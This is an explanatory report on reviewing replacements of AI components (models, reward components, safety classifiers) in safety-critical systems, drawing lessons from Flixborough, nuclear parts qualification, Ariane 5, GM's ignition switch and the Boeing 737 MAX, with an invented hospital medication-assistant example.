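# Change management when AI components are replaced in safety-critical systems

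## Safety-critical systems, their AI parts and the review of changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment, such as a chemical plant or an aircraft's controls. Change management is the procedure by which the people responsible for such a system identify a proposed change, assess its effect on safety, authorise it, test it and record it before it takes effect. Engineers developed this procedure for pipes, valves and ordinary software, but some safety-critical systems now contain AI parts trained on data. Suppliers retrain or replace these parts from time to time, and may describe the new version as equivalent to the old one. Whether the new version needs review, and how thorough that review should be, depends on what the original approval was based on.

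A system's safety assessment rests on evidence about particular parts and how they are arranged. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes the usual assessment in eight steps. Engineers look for hazards, judge how likely and how bad each one is, and work out safeguards. They then write safety requirements, design the system to meet them, and check through testing and argument that it does. The last two steps are maintenance with monitoring, and certification with documentation, which must cover every change to the system, including those made during maintenance.

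Safety evidence of this kind is of little use later unless someone has recorded the configuration of the system it was gathered for. Engineers call that recorded configuration the baseline. *Baseline configuration*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also requires that people formally review and agree on the baseline at a given point in time, and that they change it only through change control.

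A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. This definition is close to the one used in UK defence procurement, where the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) sets out the minimum a safety case should prove. A project should show that it has met its safety requirements and that those requirements match the system as designed and implemented. Evidence from earlier use of a system can count, but the contractor should then show that it applies to the updated system.

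Because a failure can kill people, someone has to show in advance that the system is safe enough. They can show this only for a fixed version of the system, called the baseline. The safety case is an argument based on evidence about that baseline, and change management keeps the baseline and the safety case consistent with each other. Once someone replaces a part, the system in use no longer matches the recorded one, and some of the evidence may no longer apply. The new system may well be safer than the old one, but nobody can justifiably claim that until they have worked out which evidence still holds.

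### The Flixborough explosion

Change review became standard practice in the process industries after an explosion in England in 1974. Nypro (UK) ran a plant near Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, that made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one section, cyclohexane, a liquid with many of the properties of petrol, ran downhill through six linked reactors at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm². On the evening of 27 March, staff found the fifth reactor leaking. The next morning the plant manager found a crack in it about six feet long.

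After the disaster, the government appointed a Court of Inquiry, which heard 173 witnesses. The Department of Employment published the Court's findings as *The Flixborough disaster* (1975). According to the Court, managers met on the morning of the inspection and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart. Only one person at the meeting was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew the cause of the crack or had inspected the other five reactors. Nobody present seems to have thought the pipe was more than "a routine plumbing job". The post of works engineer was vacant, and no mechanical engineer on site had the qualifications and authority to challenge this view. An engineer from a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, a part-owner of Nypro, was available for advice, but nobody asked him.

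The staff calculated that a 20-inch pipe, the largest suitable one on site, would carry the flow between the 28-inch openings, and that it would hold the working pressure as a simple straight pipe. But the reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed a dog-leg, and it hung between two bellows, the flexible joints that let the plant expand as it heats. Pressure inside a bent pipe between offset bellows produces a turning force. This force pushed the bellows sideways, a load they were not designed to take, while a thrust of about 38 tonnes tended to buckle the pipe at its angled joints. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. The bellows manufacturer clearly warned in its guide against using two bellows out of line without adequate support, but nobody at Nypro consulted the guide or the relevant British Standard.

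The staff then tested the assembly for leaks. They pressurised the plant with nitrogen to about 4 kg/cm², found a leak, removed the pipe to re-weld it, and tested again at the same pressure. They found no leaks this time, so they raised the pressure to 9 kg/cm² and again found none. The plant's safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm², so the pressure could in principle rise well above the levels tested. A strength test to the British Standard would have gone above 11 kg/cm². The Court judged that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly, which would have prevented the disaster.

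The plant was running again by 1 April, and the bypass worked without trouble for two months. On 1 June, the bypass failed during a restart after an unrelated repair. The cyclohexane that escaped formed a cloud and exploded with the force of about 15 to 45 tons of TNT, killing 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room, and injuring 36 more on the site. Many more people would have been there on an ordinary working day, but it was a Saturday.

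The Court found no bad workmanship. The dimensions were accurate, the welding was sound, and it placed no blame on the people who built and fitted the bypass. The bypass did the job that the meeting had in mind, which was to carry liquid from the fourth reactor to the sixth. It also passed every test it was given, but none of those tests checked for the way it eventually failed. Its two months of good service were weak evidence that it was safe, because the pressure and temperature on the last day were more severe than any it had been exposed to before, although no higher than careful operators could be expected to permit.

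People still disagree about what set off the rupture. The UK regulator's accident summary, HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, leaves open the possibility that a fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe came first. The Court examined that theory at length and rejected it. *Flixborough 50 Years On*, by Turney, a former technical director of the European Process Safety Centre, recounts a later theory that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and boiled at once. Laboratory work in 2000 confirmed that this could suddenly raise the pressure by almost 4 bar. Neither theory does much to excuse the bypass. The chemist who proposed the water theory thought that a well-designed plant would probably have survived the surge.

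The pipe was only the most visible of several changes that nobody reviewed. Staff had sprayed the fifth reactor with cooling water because of an earlier small leak, and an additive in the water caused the corrosion that cracked the steel. In *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, an article in the magazine of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, Mundy (2024) doubts that a review would necessarily have caught this, because it might have taken a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew how the steel could corrode. He also counts the works engineer's departure as a change.

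The Court concluded that Nypro had introduced into a well-designed plant "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that companies design, construct, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant. This rule covers the quality of modifications but not how anyone would notice that one was under way. In *Flixborough*, Turney (2014) traces the first call for a formal procedure to an article in the opening issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, an engineering journal founded in the months after the explosion. The article recommended that every works have a system for checking spending proposals, "however small", for unforeseen effects on safety equipment. Turney believes such a system, together with the Court's design rules, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster.

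The Flixborough case applies only partly to equivalent parts. No one there claimed that a pipe was the same thing as a reactor, and the pipe would have fallen far outside the exemption that US process-safety rules now give to a "replacement in kind", one that satisfies the original design specification. The relevant mistake came earlier, when the people at the meeting worked from a simple idea of what the missing part did, found something else that did it, and so never asked what other requirements the new part would have to meet in the plant.

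### The three AI parts

An engineer can compare two pipes by their dimensions, material and wall thickness, but a reviewer has much less to examine when comparing machine-learned components. According to the National Academies, data specify what counts as correct for such a component, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Formal proof methods do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers rely on testing instead. Tests can also miss faults. One image system that told bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background, so it could have scored very well on any set of test pictures with the usual scenery.

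Three kinds of AI part come up repeatedly in this subject, and they sit in different places.

The model is the part that produces the system's actions or advice. It turns inputs into a steering command, a diagnosis or a piece of text, which a machine or a person then uses. If the model fails, the wrong action or advice takes effect unless a later check catches it.

A reward component is a function or model that scores outputs during training. The training process adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The reward component is used only in training and is not part of the running system. Suppose a faulty one gives slightly higher scores to shorter advice. Nothing breaks at first, but the next model trained with it occasionally omits a warning. That model keeps doing so after the supplier has corrected the reward component, until somebody retrains it. A list of the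 software on the user's machines would not include the reward component, which is a good reason for a baseline to record how a model was produced as well as which model is running.

A safety classifier is a model that labels or scores inputs or outputs so that the system can block harmful ones or pass them to a person. If a classifier that checks outputs misses something harmful, the user comes to harm only if the model has also made a mistake, so a weak classifier can go unnoticed for as long as the model behaves well. A classifier can also block something harmless, in which case people lose useful advice and may start looking for ways around it. The National Academies discuss a similar component, the detector that decides whether a driver-assistance system is still within the conditions it was designed for, such as a freeway in daylight and good weather. A machine-learned detector will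 make errors of its own, which can threaten safety. Safety classifiers and detectors of this kind therefore need evidence that they work as much as the systems they protect do.

The parts also affect one another. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that are trained on data from a university hospital's patients and then perform worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients. A new model could plausibly make an unchanged classifier perform worse too, by wording its advice in ways that were not in the classifier's training data.

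### An invented example: the medication assistant

The hospital and numbers in this example are invented. The hospital's doctors write 10,000 medication orders a day, and an AI assistant checks each one. A language model reads the order and the patient's record (age, weight, kidney function, allergies, other drugs) and writes brief advice: give the drug as ordered, change the dose, or ask a pharmacist. A safety classifier checks the advice before any staff see it. If the classifier labels the advice dangerous, it blocks the advice and sends the order to a pharmacist. Every quarter the supplier retrains the language model, using a reward component that scores sample advice for accuracy and clarity.

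The assistant handles about 10,000 orders a day and roughly 900,000 between retrainings, so a fault that affects one order in 10,000 occurs about once a day. The baseline would need to record the versions of the language model and the classifier, the score at which the classifier blocks, and the reward component and data used in the latest retraining. The hospital's safety case depends on tests of that combination.

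If the hospital were in England, it would share the work of making the case with the supplier. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* concerns two mandatory standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. Under DCB0129, the supplier writes a clinical safety case report. The hospital has a right to see this report, as NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains, but must still assess the risks in its own setting. According to NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements*, the hospital's duty covers a "new or modified" system, so a supplier that calls a part equivalent is more or less claiming that it has made no modification that matters.

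Now the supplier offers a replacement that it describes as equivalent. It might be a newer language model with the same interface and the same score on the supplier's benchmark, a classifier with the same danger categories, or a reward component with the same name. But nobody has yet compared its behaviour with that of the old part on this hospital's orders. Until somebody does, the replacement is only nominally equivalent, meaning that the claim of equivalence rests on a shared name, role, interface or headline score.

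Mundy wants rigorous reviews but warns that a slow process can delay safety improvements and tempt people to bypass it. A hospital that held back each quarterly update for months to review it might keep a worse model in service. Without a review, though, the hospital takes the supplier's word for a change that the supplier may not have tested in the hospital's conditions. If the reward component is replaced, the hospital might not even hear that there is a change to review, because nothing on its own machines changes until the next retrained model arrives.

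## Identical, equivalent and different: how engineers classify a replacement part

Industrial plants replace worn gaskets, pumps and valves too often to hold a full safety review for each one, so engineers classify replacements before deciding how much review each one gets. Industries define these classes differently, so a part that a chemical plant could fit without any change review might need a documented engineering evaluation at a nuclear plant.

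### The exemption for replacements in kind

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Its *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, the time it needs, and who must authorise it. The employer must also train workers whose jobs the change affects before the process restarts. None of this applies to a replacement in kind, which OSHA defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification".

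Because the definition is so short, how well it works depends almost entirely on how good the specification is. If a plant specifies a valve by size, material, pressure rating and design temperature, then any valve that matches on those four points is a replacement in kind, regardless of who made it or how. The new valve can differ in a property that nobody wrote down, and the change procedure will not apply. Elsewhere in the same rule, however, OSHA requires employers to make sure that spare parts suit the process they are meant for.

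In 2004, a consultant whose clients mostly ran ammonia refrigeration systems asked OSHA how much paperwork the exemption involves. In his example, a site labels a job a replacement in kind, and the maintenance manager checks the label and agrees. He asked whether the site had to keep a file to prove this to an inspector. OSHA (2006) replied that the change-management rule required no such file, but that the employer must still keep information about the equipment, including every original or replacement component part. An inspector should therefore be able to find out which part is installed, but perhaps not why someone judged that it met the specification. When an equipment change does go through review, the employer must keep the records for the life of the process, because people planning later changes need to know the original design and everything that has happened to it since.

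AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Replacement in Kind* (2020) is guidance for industrial sites from an insurance group's loss-prevention advisers. They support the exemption because a change procedure that had to cover every maintenance job would soon break down. But they also see a paradox in it, since someone has to review a replacement to know that it qualifies to skip the review.

Their remedy is for each site to keep a list of example replacements in kind. The site reviews each common type of maintenance job once and lists those that qualify. After that, anyone planning a job that is identical to a listed example can go ahead without another review.

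The guidance includes a starter list of exempt jobs alongside similar ones that count as changes. For example, raising the process temperature within the specified limits is exempt, but cutting the cooling time below its limit is a change. Replacing carbon steel with stainless steel or fitting pipe with a thicker wall also counts as a change, so even an apparent upgrade gets a review.

Replacing a valve with one that is the same in all respects is exempt. But suppose the old valve has a rising stem, which moves outwards as the valve opens, and the new one does not, while the operating procedure tells the operator to open the valve by a set number of turns. AXA XL Risk Consulting counts this as a change. It doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that the same number of turns may open the new valve by a different amount, and the operator can no longer check by looking at the stem.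 The two valves might have the same size, material and pressure rating, and someone who compared them without reading the operating procedure would not know that the difference in stems matters.

Even a good list goes out of date. Manufacturers often change production methods, gasket materials or pressure ratings, so the part on the shelf may not be the one the site reviewed. The plant may have changed as well. Staff sometimes adjust a process to make up for wear in an old part, so a new part made exactly to the original design goes into a process tuned for a worn one.

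### The stricter test in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves less to the specification. By the late 1980s, fewer manufacturers were running the special quality programmes that nuclear work requires, so power plants were buying more ordinary commercial parts and checking them themselves before using them for safety. NRC staff inspected these checks at 13 plant operators and found violations at all but one. *Licensee Commercial-Grade Procurement and Dedication Programs* (1991), an NRC letter to every operator of a US power reactor, set out what operators should have been doing.

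Under this letter, a "like-for-like" replacement has to be identical to the original. A part counts as identical if, for example, the plant bought it from the same vendor at the same time as the original, or if the plant can verify that the design, materials and manufacturing process have not changed since. A matching part number does not prove that the part is identical. If the plant finds any difference, the part is only "similar", and engineers must evaluate whether the difference could stop it from performing its safety function. If the part is identical, the plant does not have to identify its safety function.

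Suppose a manufacturer starts casting a valve body by a new method but keeps all the specified dimensions and ratings. A chemical plant whose specification does not mention casting would classify the new valve as a replacement in kind, while a nuclear plant would classify it as a similar item and have to evaluate it. The nuclear plant's test gives some protection against an incomplete specification, because engineers examine a new production method even when nobody thought to specify the old one. However, they also spend time on many differences that turn out to be harmless.

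The inspectors also found that some plants had checked parts only under normal operating conditions, although safety equipment must also work in an accident. A plant cannot fully test a welded or heat-treated part without destroying it, so the NRC advised that the plant might have to send someone to watch it being made.

### Equivalent parts and their critical characteristics

A replacement part that is not identical to the original may still be acceptable. NRC staff have recently had to apply this idea to parts made by new methods such as 3D printing. Sydnor's *Implementation of Quality Assurance Criteria and 10 CFR 50.59*, a staff draft issued for public comment, advises plants not to treat such a part as like-for-like when the original was made by traditional methods. The new process could alter the material's properties even if the part has the same shape. Engineers can instead carry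 out an equivalency evaluation, a technical check that the part can still perform the required function. If they find no adverse effect on that function, they may call the part equivalent.

A 3D-printed thimble plugging device made by Westinghouse went into a reactor at the Byron plant in Illinois in March 2020 under a rule that lets operators make some changes without amending their licence. But if an original part had to meet an industry code for its fabrication, and no comparable code covers the new method yet, Sydnor thinks an equivalency evaluation may not be enough and the plant may have to treat the replacement as a design change.

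An equivalency evaluation needs a list of properties to compare. Critical characteristics are the properties that someone must verify to have reasonable assurance that a part will perform its safety function. The NRC sets no minimum or maximum number of critical characteristics, and the same part can have different ones depending on where it is used.

*Guidelines for the Technical Evaluation of Replacement Items in Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes a method for finding these properties. Engineers begin with what the part has to do and the harshest conditions in which it has to do it. They then work out how the part could plausibly fail in those conditions and how each failure would affect the surrounding equipment. Finally, they list the properties that prevent those failures.

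EPRI gives the example of a bolt or similar fastener that holds the housing of a control-rod drive, the mechanism that moves the rods used to control the reactor. A stronger fastener could fracture in this position, because the housing vibrates heavily and the stronger material is less ductile, meaning that it stretches less before it breaks. An engineer would naturally compare the fasteners' strength, and might well accept the stronger one as at least equivalent. EPRI points out that without the analysis of failures, the engineer might never have compared ductility. In another example, a harder surface may be unsuitable because the designers intended the original part to wear out before the parts next to it. When a replacement is better in some property, the evaluation therefore has to establish whether that property is the one that matters in that position. For the same reason, a part that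 is equivalent in one application may not be equivalent in another.

EPRI keeps two lists of characteristics that are easy to confuse. Engineers use the longer one, which covers everything essential to the part's form, fit and function, to decide whether a different part would be suitable. Buyers use the shorter one on delivery to check that they received the part they ordered. A fastener can pass that check even if the plant ordered the wrong one. Sydnor warns that checking the shorter list cannot show that a new design is equivalent.

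### Interchangeable and substitute items

Armed forces supply the same parts to many users and machines, so they also need to specify where a swap is allowed. The Defense Department's *Definitions of interchangeable, substitute, and replacement items* (1959) was a military standard devoted to these terms, and a later standard on configuration management, *MIL-STD-973*, also listed them separately.

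US defence documents describe an interchangeable item as equivalent to another in performance, reliability and maintainability. People can swap the two without selecting a particular specimen for fit or performance, and without altering either item or adjoining ones, except for adjustment. *Part and Supplier Qualification Requirements*, a US defence guide to parts, states that a substitute can replace the original "only under specified conditions, or in particular applications". A battery that powers a radio well except in freezing weather would be a substitute, and calling it interchangeable could leave a military unit in the mountains without a working radio.

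The same guide has a third term, the alternate part, for one that is equivalent to the original in performance, reliability and maintainability. Under the guide, an alternate part should still go through the same review and approval as the original, and substitutes need approval too. OSHA, by contrast, exempts from review any part that meets its specification. The defence approach is slower, but it avoids AXA XL's paradox because nobody has to decide in advance that a review is unnecessary.

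### Ariane 5: the same software on a different rocket

All these schemes compare a new part with an old one. They work less well when the part stays the same but its surroundings change. This happened with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and exploded less than a minute after launch on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry board, which Lions chaired.

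Ariane 5 steered using an inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's design, and its software in particular, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. One software routine aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could resume quickly if the countdown stopped in its last seconds. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers left it in to keep the two systems alike. The board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

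The routine calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not get that high in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The unit's computer shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit could not take over, because it ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

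The engineers had analysed the software for this kind of error, found seven variables that could cause it, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning held for horizontal velocity on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

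Testing did not make up for this gap. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but nobody tested it against the new trajectory. In 1992, the project decided to use a software stand-in for the unit in its full-flight simulations, partly because it considered the real unit already fully qualified. According to Lions, a ground test with simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault.

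Under OSHA's definition, the software would have counted as a replacement in kind, because it satisfied a specification that did not include the new trajectory. It might also have passed the nuclear test for an identical item, which is about changes in the part and its manufacture. Applying EPRI's guidelines would have revealed the problem, because they allow a plant to rely on an earlier evaluation only if the part has not physically changed and is not going into a different application. A rocket with a different trajectory is a different application. Old evidence therefore applies to an identical part only while the part works in the conditions that the evidence covered.

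### What counts as identical for an AI model

Nobody wrote these rules for AI models, so they apply to AI only by analogy. A reviewer would first have to decide what counts as the "part", because a model's behaviour depends on several things that a supplier can change separately.

The most obvious are the weights, the numbers that training produces, which run into the billions in a large language model. Someone who holds two copies can verify that all the weights match by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. This makes software easier to check than valves, since no plant can show that two valves are the same all the way through. But the hospital with the medication assistant may use the model over the internet and never hold the file, and would then have to rely on the supplier's word.

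Suppliers sometimes reduce the numerical precision of a model's weights, which is the number of bits used to store each one, so that the model runs faster and costs less. This rounds the weights, so the model is no longer identical to the original even though nobody has retrained it, and the supplier may well keep the same name.

The runtime is the software and hardware that carry out the model's calculations. It can affect the result because computers round as they go, so the order of the steps matters. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A different chip or software library may add numbers in a different order. This is usually harmless, but a language model writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, and each choice influences the next. If "give" and "reduce" are almost tied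 as the first word of the advice, a rounding difference could determine which one the model writes.

AXA XL Risk Consulting counts running an identical control scheme on equivalent computer hardware as a replacement in kind. That makes sense for a controller, where a tiny error in a temperature setting stays tiny. This classification is less convincing for a language model, and the hospital would do better to treat a new runtime as a similar item. A modest evaluation could be enough. For example, the hospital could run past orders on both systems and have a pharmacist read the cases where the advice differs.

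The prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every order) must match word for word, and so must the layout of the patient record it receives. The settings include how randomly the model chooses words and how long its answer may be. A lower length limit could cut off a warning at the end of the advice. If the settings allow randomness, the same model can answer the same order differently, so the hospital would need statistical tests rather than comparisons of single answers to tell whether two systems match.

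In the strict nuclear sense, the weights, precision, runtime, prompt and settings must all match. As the valve example shows, the procedures around the model need checking too. Suppose the hospital's system blocks any advice that the safety classifier scores above 0.8, a threshold that plays the same role as the number of turns in the valve procedure. If a new classifier gives a score of 0.7 to dangerous advice that the old one would have blocked, the advice gets through, even if the new classifier is just as good at telling dangerous advice from safe advice.

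Retraining a model changes its weights, which is more like changing how a part is manufactured than fitting a spare. The retrained model may have the same structure and interface as the old one but different internal properties, much as a 3D-printed part can differ internally from a cast part of the same shape. The training data correspond roughly to the materials and the training procedure to the manufacturing process, so a supplier that retrains on new data every quarter is changing the materials, and one that replaces the reward component is changing the process.

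A model retrained with the same data and the same procedure is at best a similar item, so the supplier has to show that it is equivalent. The NRC accepts a new batch of valves as identical if the plant can verify that nothing has changed, but retraining normally changes a model's weights, because training often starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. A bolt manufacturer can measure how much its batches vary and knows what variation a bolt can tolerate, but nobody can set a comparable tolerance for billions of weights, because the size of a difference in the weights does not show how it will affect the model's advice.

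This task is probably harder than the comparison with nuclear parts suggests. Sydnor deals only with passive parts, which do their job without moving or switching, and whose likely failures, such as fatigue and corrosion, engineers know well. A language model can go wrong in many more ways, so a list of its critical characteristics is much more likely to miss one. The nuclear inspectors' point about welds also applies, because the hospital cannot tell from a finished model how the supplier made it and would need the training records.

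As Ariane 5 showed, an identical component can face conditions it was not tested for, and comparing files will not reveal this. If the hospital opens a children's ward, its medication assistant may be bit-for-bit identical, but the tests on adult patients' orders no longer cover all of its work. The same is true of an unchanged safety classifier when the supplier replaces the language model, so a reviewer should also examine the parts that were not replaced.

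## Specifying a component by its name or by its behaviour

OSHA exempts a replacement part from review if it satisfies the design specification, so whether a part is reviewed can depend on what kind of specification the plant has written. A specification by label identifies the required component by its name, part number, version or category. A specification by behaviour states what the component must and must not do, in which conditions and within what tolerance.

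General Motors (GM) specified the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car that went on sale in 2004, both by name and by behaviour. The name was part number 10392423. The behaviour included how hard the key should be to turn. According to *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment*, a set of internal GM slides, moving the key from "run" to "accessory" should take 20 newton-centimetres (N-cm, a measure of turning force), give or take 5.

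A storekeeper can check a part number in seconds. The number is evidence of safety only because somebody once tested a part that carried it, and it remains good evidence only if the manufacturer assigns a new number whenever the part changes in a way that matters. NRC staff warned nuclear plants against relying on manufacturers to do this. Measuring a property such as turning force takes an instrument and more time, but the result does not depend on how well anyone kept the records. However, measurements cover only the properties that somebody thought to list.

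### The GM ignition switch

In GM's Chevrolet Cobalt, a spring-loaded plunger in the ignition switch held the key in position. If a heavy key ring or the driver's knee moved the key out of "run" while the car was moving, the engine cut out and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* summarises the report that GM commissioned from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor. The switch took less force to turn than GM's specification required. Increasing the force would have required further changes, and in 2002 the engineer in charge, Ray DeGiorgio, approved the switch as it was. GM has admitted that the defective switches caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths.

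A specification by behaviour gives no protection if nobody enforces it. In October 2004, somebody at GM filed a report that the key took too little effort to turn and might turn during driving. According to GM's slides, staff closed the report without action on the grounds that the part met requirements.

In April 2006, DeGiorgio approved a new design with a longer plunger and a stronger spring. It went into production some time after 26 June, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reports that he broke GM's rules by keeping the old part number. He later testified that he did not remember authorising the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM inquiry into defective ignition switch draws fire* (2014).

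A switch of the new design was almost twice as hard to turn as one of the old design. McSwain Engineering (2014), in slides published by the House of Representatives, lists a turning force of 9.24 N-cm for a 2005 switch, far below GM's tolerance, and 17.57 N-cm for a new service part, which was within it. This does not show that every new switch was good enough, and Delphi, the manufacturer, told a House committee that the redesigned switch also failed GM's standards, according to Gardner Web's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn’t Meet Specs*.

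GM's investigators did not know about the redesign for years. MPR News reports that John Sprague, an engineer who began tracking the airbag failures in 2007, noticed that they stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether someone had changed the switch. DeGiorgio denied it when asked in 2009. In May 2012, GM staff measured the switches in 44 vehicles at a salvage yard. The sample included 2007 vehicles with the longer plunger, but GM could not tell whether the factory had fitted it or a garage had done so during a later repair.

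An expert for a law firm suing GM finally X-rayed switches from two model years and found that they differed. Delphi confirmed the redesign to GM on 29 October 2013, and the recall began the following February. Valukas thought GM's investigators would very likely have finished much sooner if they had known about the change.

The unchanged part number was more misleading because the new switch was an improvement. Failures became rarer in newer cars, and nobody could find the reason in the records. Old and new switches could also be stocked together. A Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News (2014) found the part still on sale under the old number, and mechanics said they could not tell which design they were buying. One owner wrote to the safety regulator, worried that a garage had repaired a 2008 car with an old switch from stock.

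### The case against renumbering every revision

Some people in the car trade thought the criticism of GM was unfair. Auto Service World's *GM's ignition switch saga* argues that suppliers constantly make small changes to improve reliability or cut costs, and commonly track them by the drawing's revision number. It says that a new part number for every revision would cause chaos in the supply chain, and that customers get one only if a change significantly alters the part's form, fit or function. In the magazine's view, a slightly stiffer spring did not qualify, because the problem at first looked like a matter of convenience.

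The point about chaos is reasonable, and AXA XL Risk Consulting makes a similar one about change procedures that cover every maintenance job. But tracking by drawing revision works only if someone can find out which revision of the part is in a particular car. Delphi had the details of the redesign, yet in late 2013 GM's slides still listed its introduction date as unknown. Press reports also disagree on the date. Lincoln Daily News gives 2007, while *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain* (Amend, 2014) gives 2008.

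The redesign also seems to meet the magazine's condition for a new part number. The switch's job was to hold the key in place, and according to McSwain Engineering's figures, the force needed to move the key almost doubled. People at GM considered this a matter of convenience because they did not realise that the airbags depended on the key's position. A rule that requires new part numbers only for changes that affect safety will fail when nobody yet knows that a change does so.

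A manufacturer can avoid most of the chaos by keeping one part number for ordering and marking each part with its revision or production date. Amend reports that GM now has a specifications analyst work with the engineer on every part change to make sure the company documents it and can track it. The trade's objection is much weaker for AI parts, because a supplier can give every version its own identifier without relabelling any stock.

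### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the GM case, the unchanged label hid a change from accident investigators. Boeing also made a change under an existing name, but did so before the 737 MAX was approved. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward and higher, and they could push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

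The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how MCAS changed. Originally it could act only at higher speeds and move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing allowed it to act at lower speeds too, because test pilots had found the aircraft handled badly near a stall. Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the old one, but kept the name MCAS.

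An international panel of aviation authorities later found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or some safety documents to describe the extension to low speeds. On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee's staff could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

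Boeing used the name MCAS for two different designs. The earlier version, on the KC-46 military refuelling aircraft, took readings from at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The 737 MAX version relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. In both MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to keep pushing the nose down.

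Boeing staff had also discussed in 2013 what to call the function. An entry in the company's compliance database included the complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The staff agreed to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the function externally as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function. They were concerned that presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that the description was technically accurate.

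Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider operating range, that FAA staff had observed the expanded version in test flights, and that its communications had called MCAS new. A draft FAA review found gaps in the information but no breach of the rules. The name alone therefore did not hide the change, but an official who knew MCAS from its early description had little reason to look at it again. The FAA process produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft, none of them specifically on MCAS. The international panel thought the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood the function.

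### Labels for AI parts

People who buy and operate AI parts use at least six kinds of label, and some of them guarantee very little.

| Label | What it guarantees | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | The supplier and the product line | The model itself |
| Moving alias, such as "latest" | Access to the version that the supplier currently chooses | Almost anything, without any action by the user |
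| Fixed or dated version | The supplier's promise to keep the same model under that name | The runtime and any filters around the model, unless the promise covers them |
| Hash (checksum) of the weights | That two files are almost certainly identical | The prompt, settings, runtime and inputs |
| Role, such as "toxicity filter" | The job the supplier intends the part to do | What it counts as toxic, and how often it is wrong |
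| Benchmark score | An average result on one test with one set-up | Which cases it gets right, and its results elsewhere |

A moving alias is a name that the supplier redirects to newer models. If the hospital's medication assistant requests its language model through an alias, the model that checks Tuesday's orders may differ from Monday's, and researchers have measured large differences between versions of hosted models. No review starts, because nobody at the hospital has proposed a change. A fixed version avoids this, but the hospital has to install improvements deliberately and may have to switch models at a bad time if the supplier withdraws the old version. A sensible arrangement is to run a fixed version on live orders and try the alias on past ones, so that staff see how the next model performs before they depend on it.

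The exact model version does not by itself determine how well a system performs. A model that works through a task in many steps also needs a harness, the software that presents the task to the model and carries out its moves. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with one harness and 90% with another that keeps better track of the model's earlier moves. A buyer who specified only the model version could get either result.

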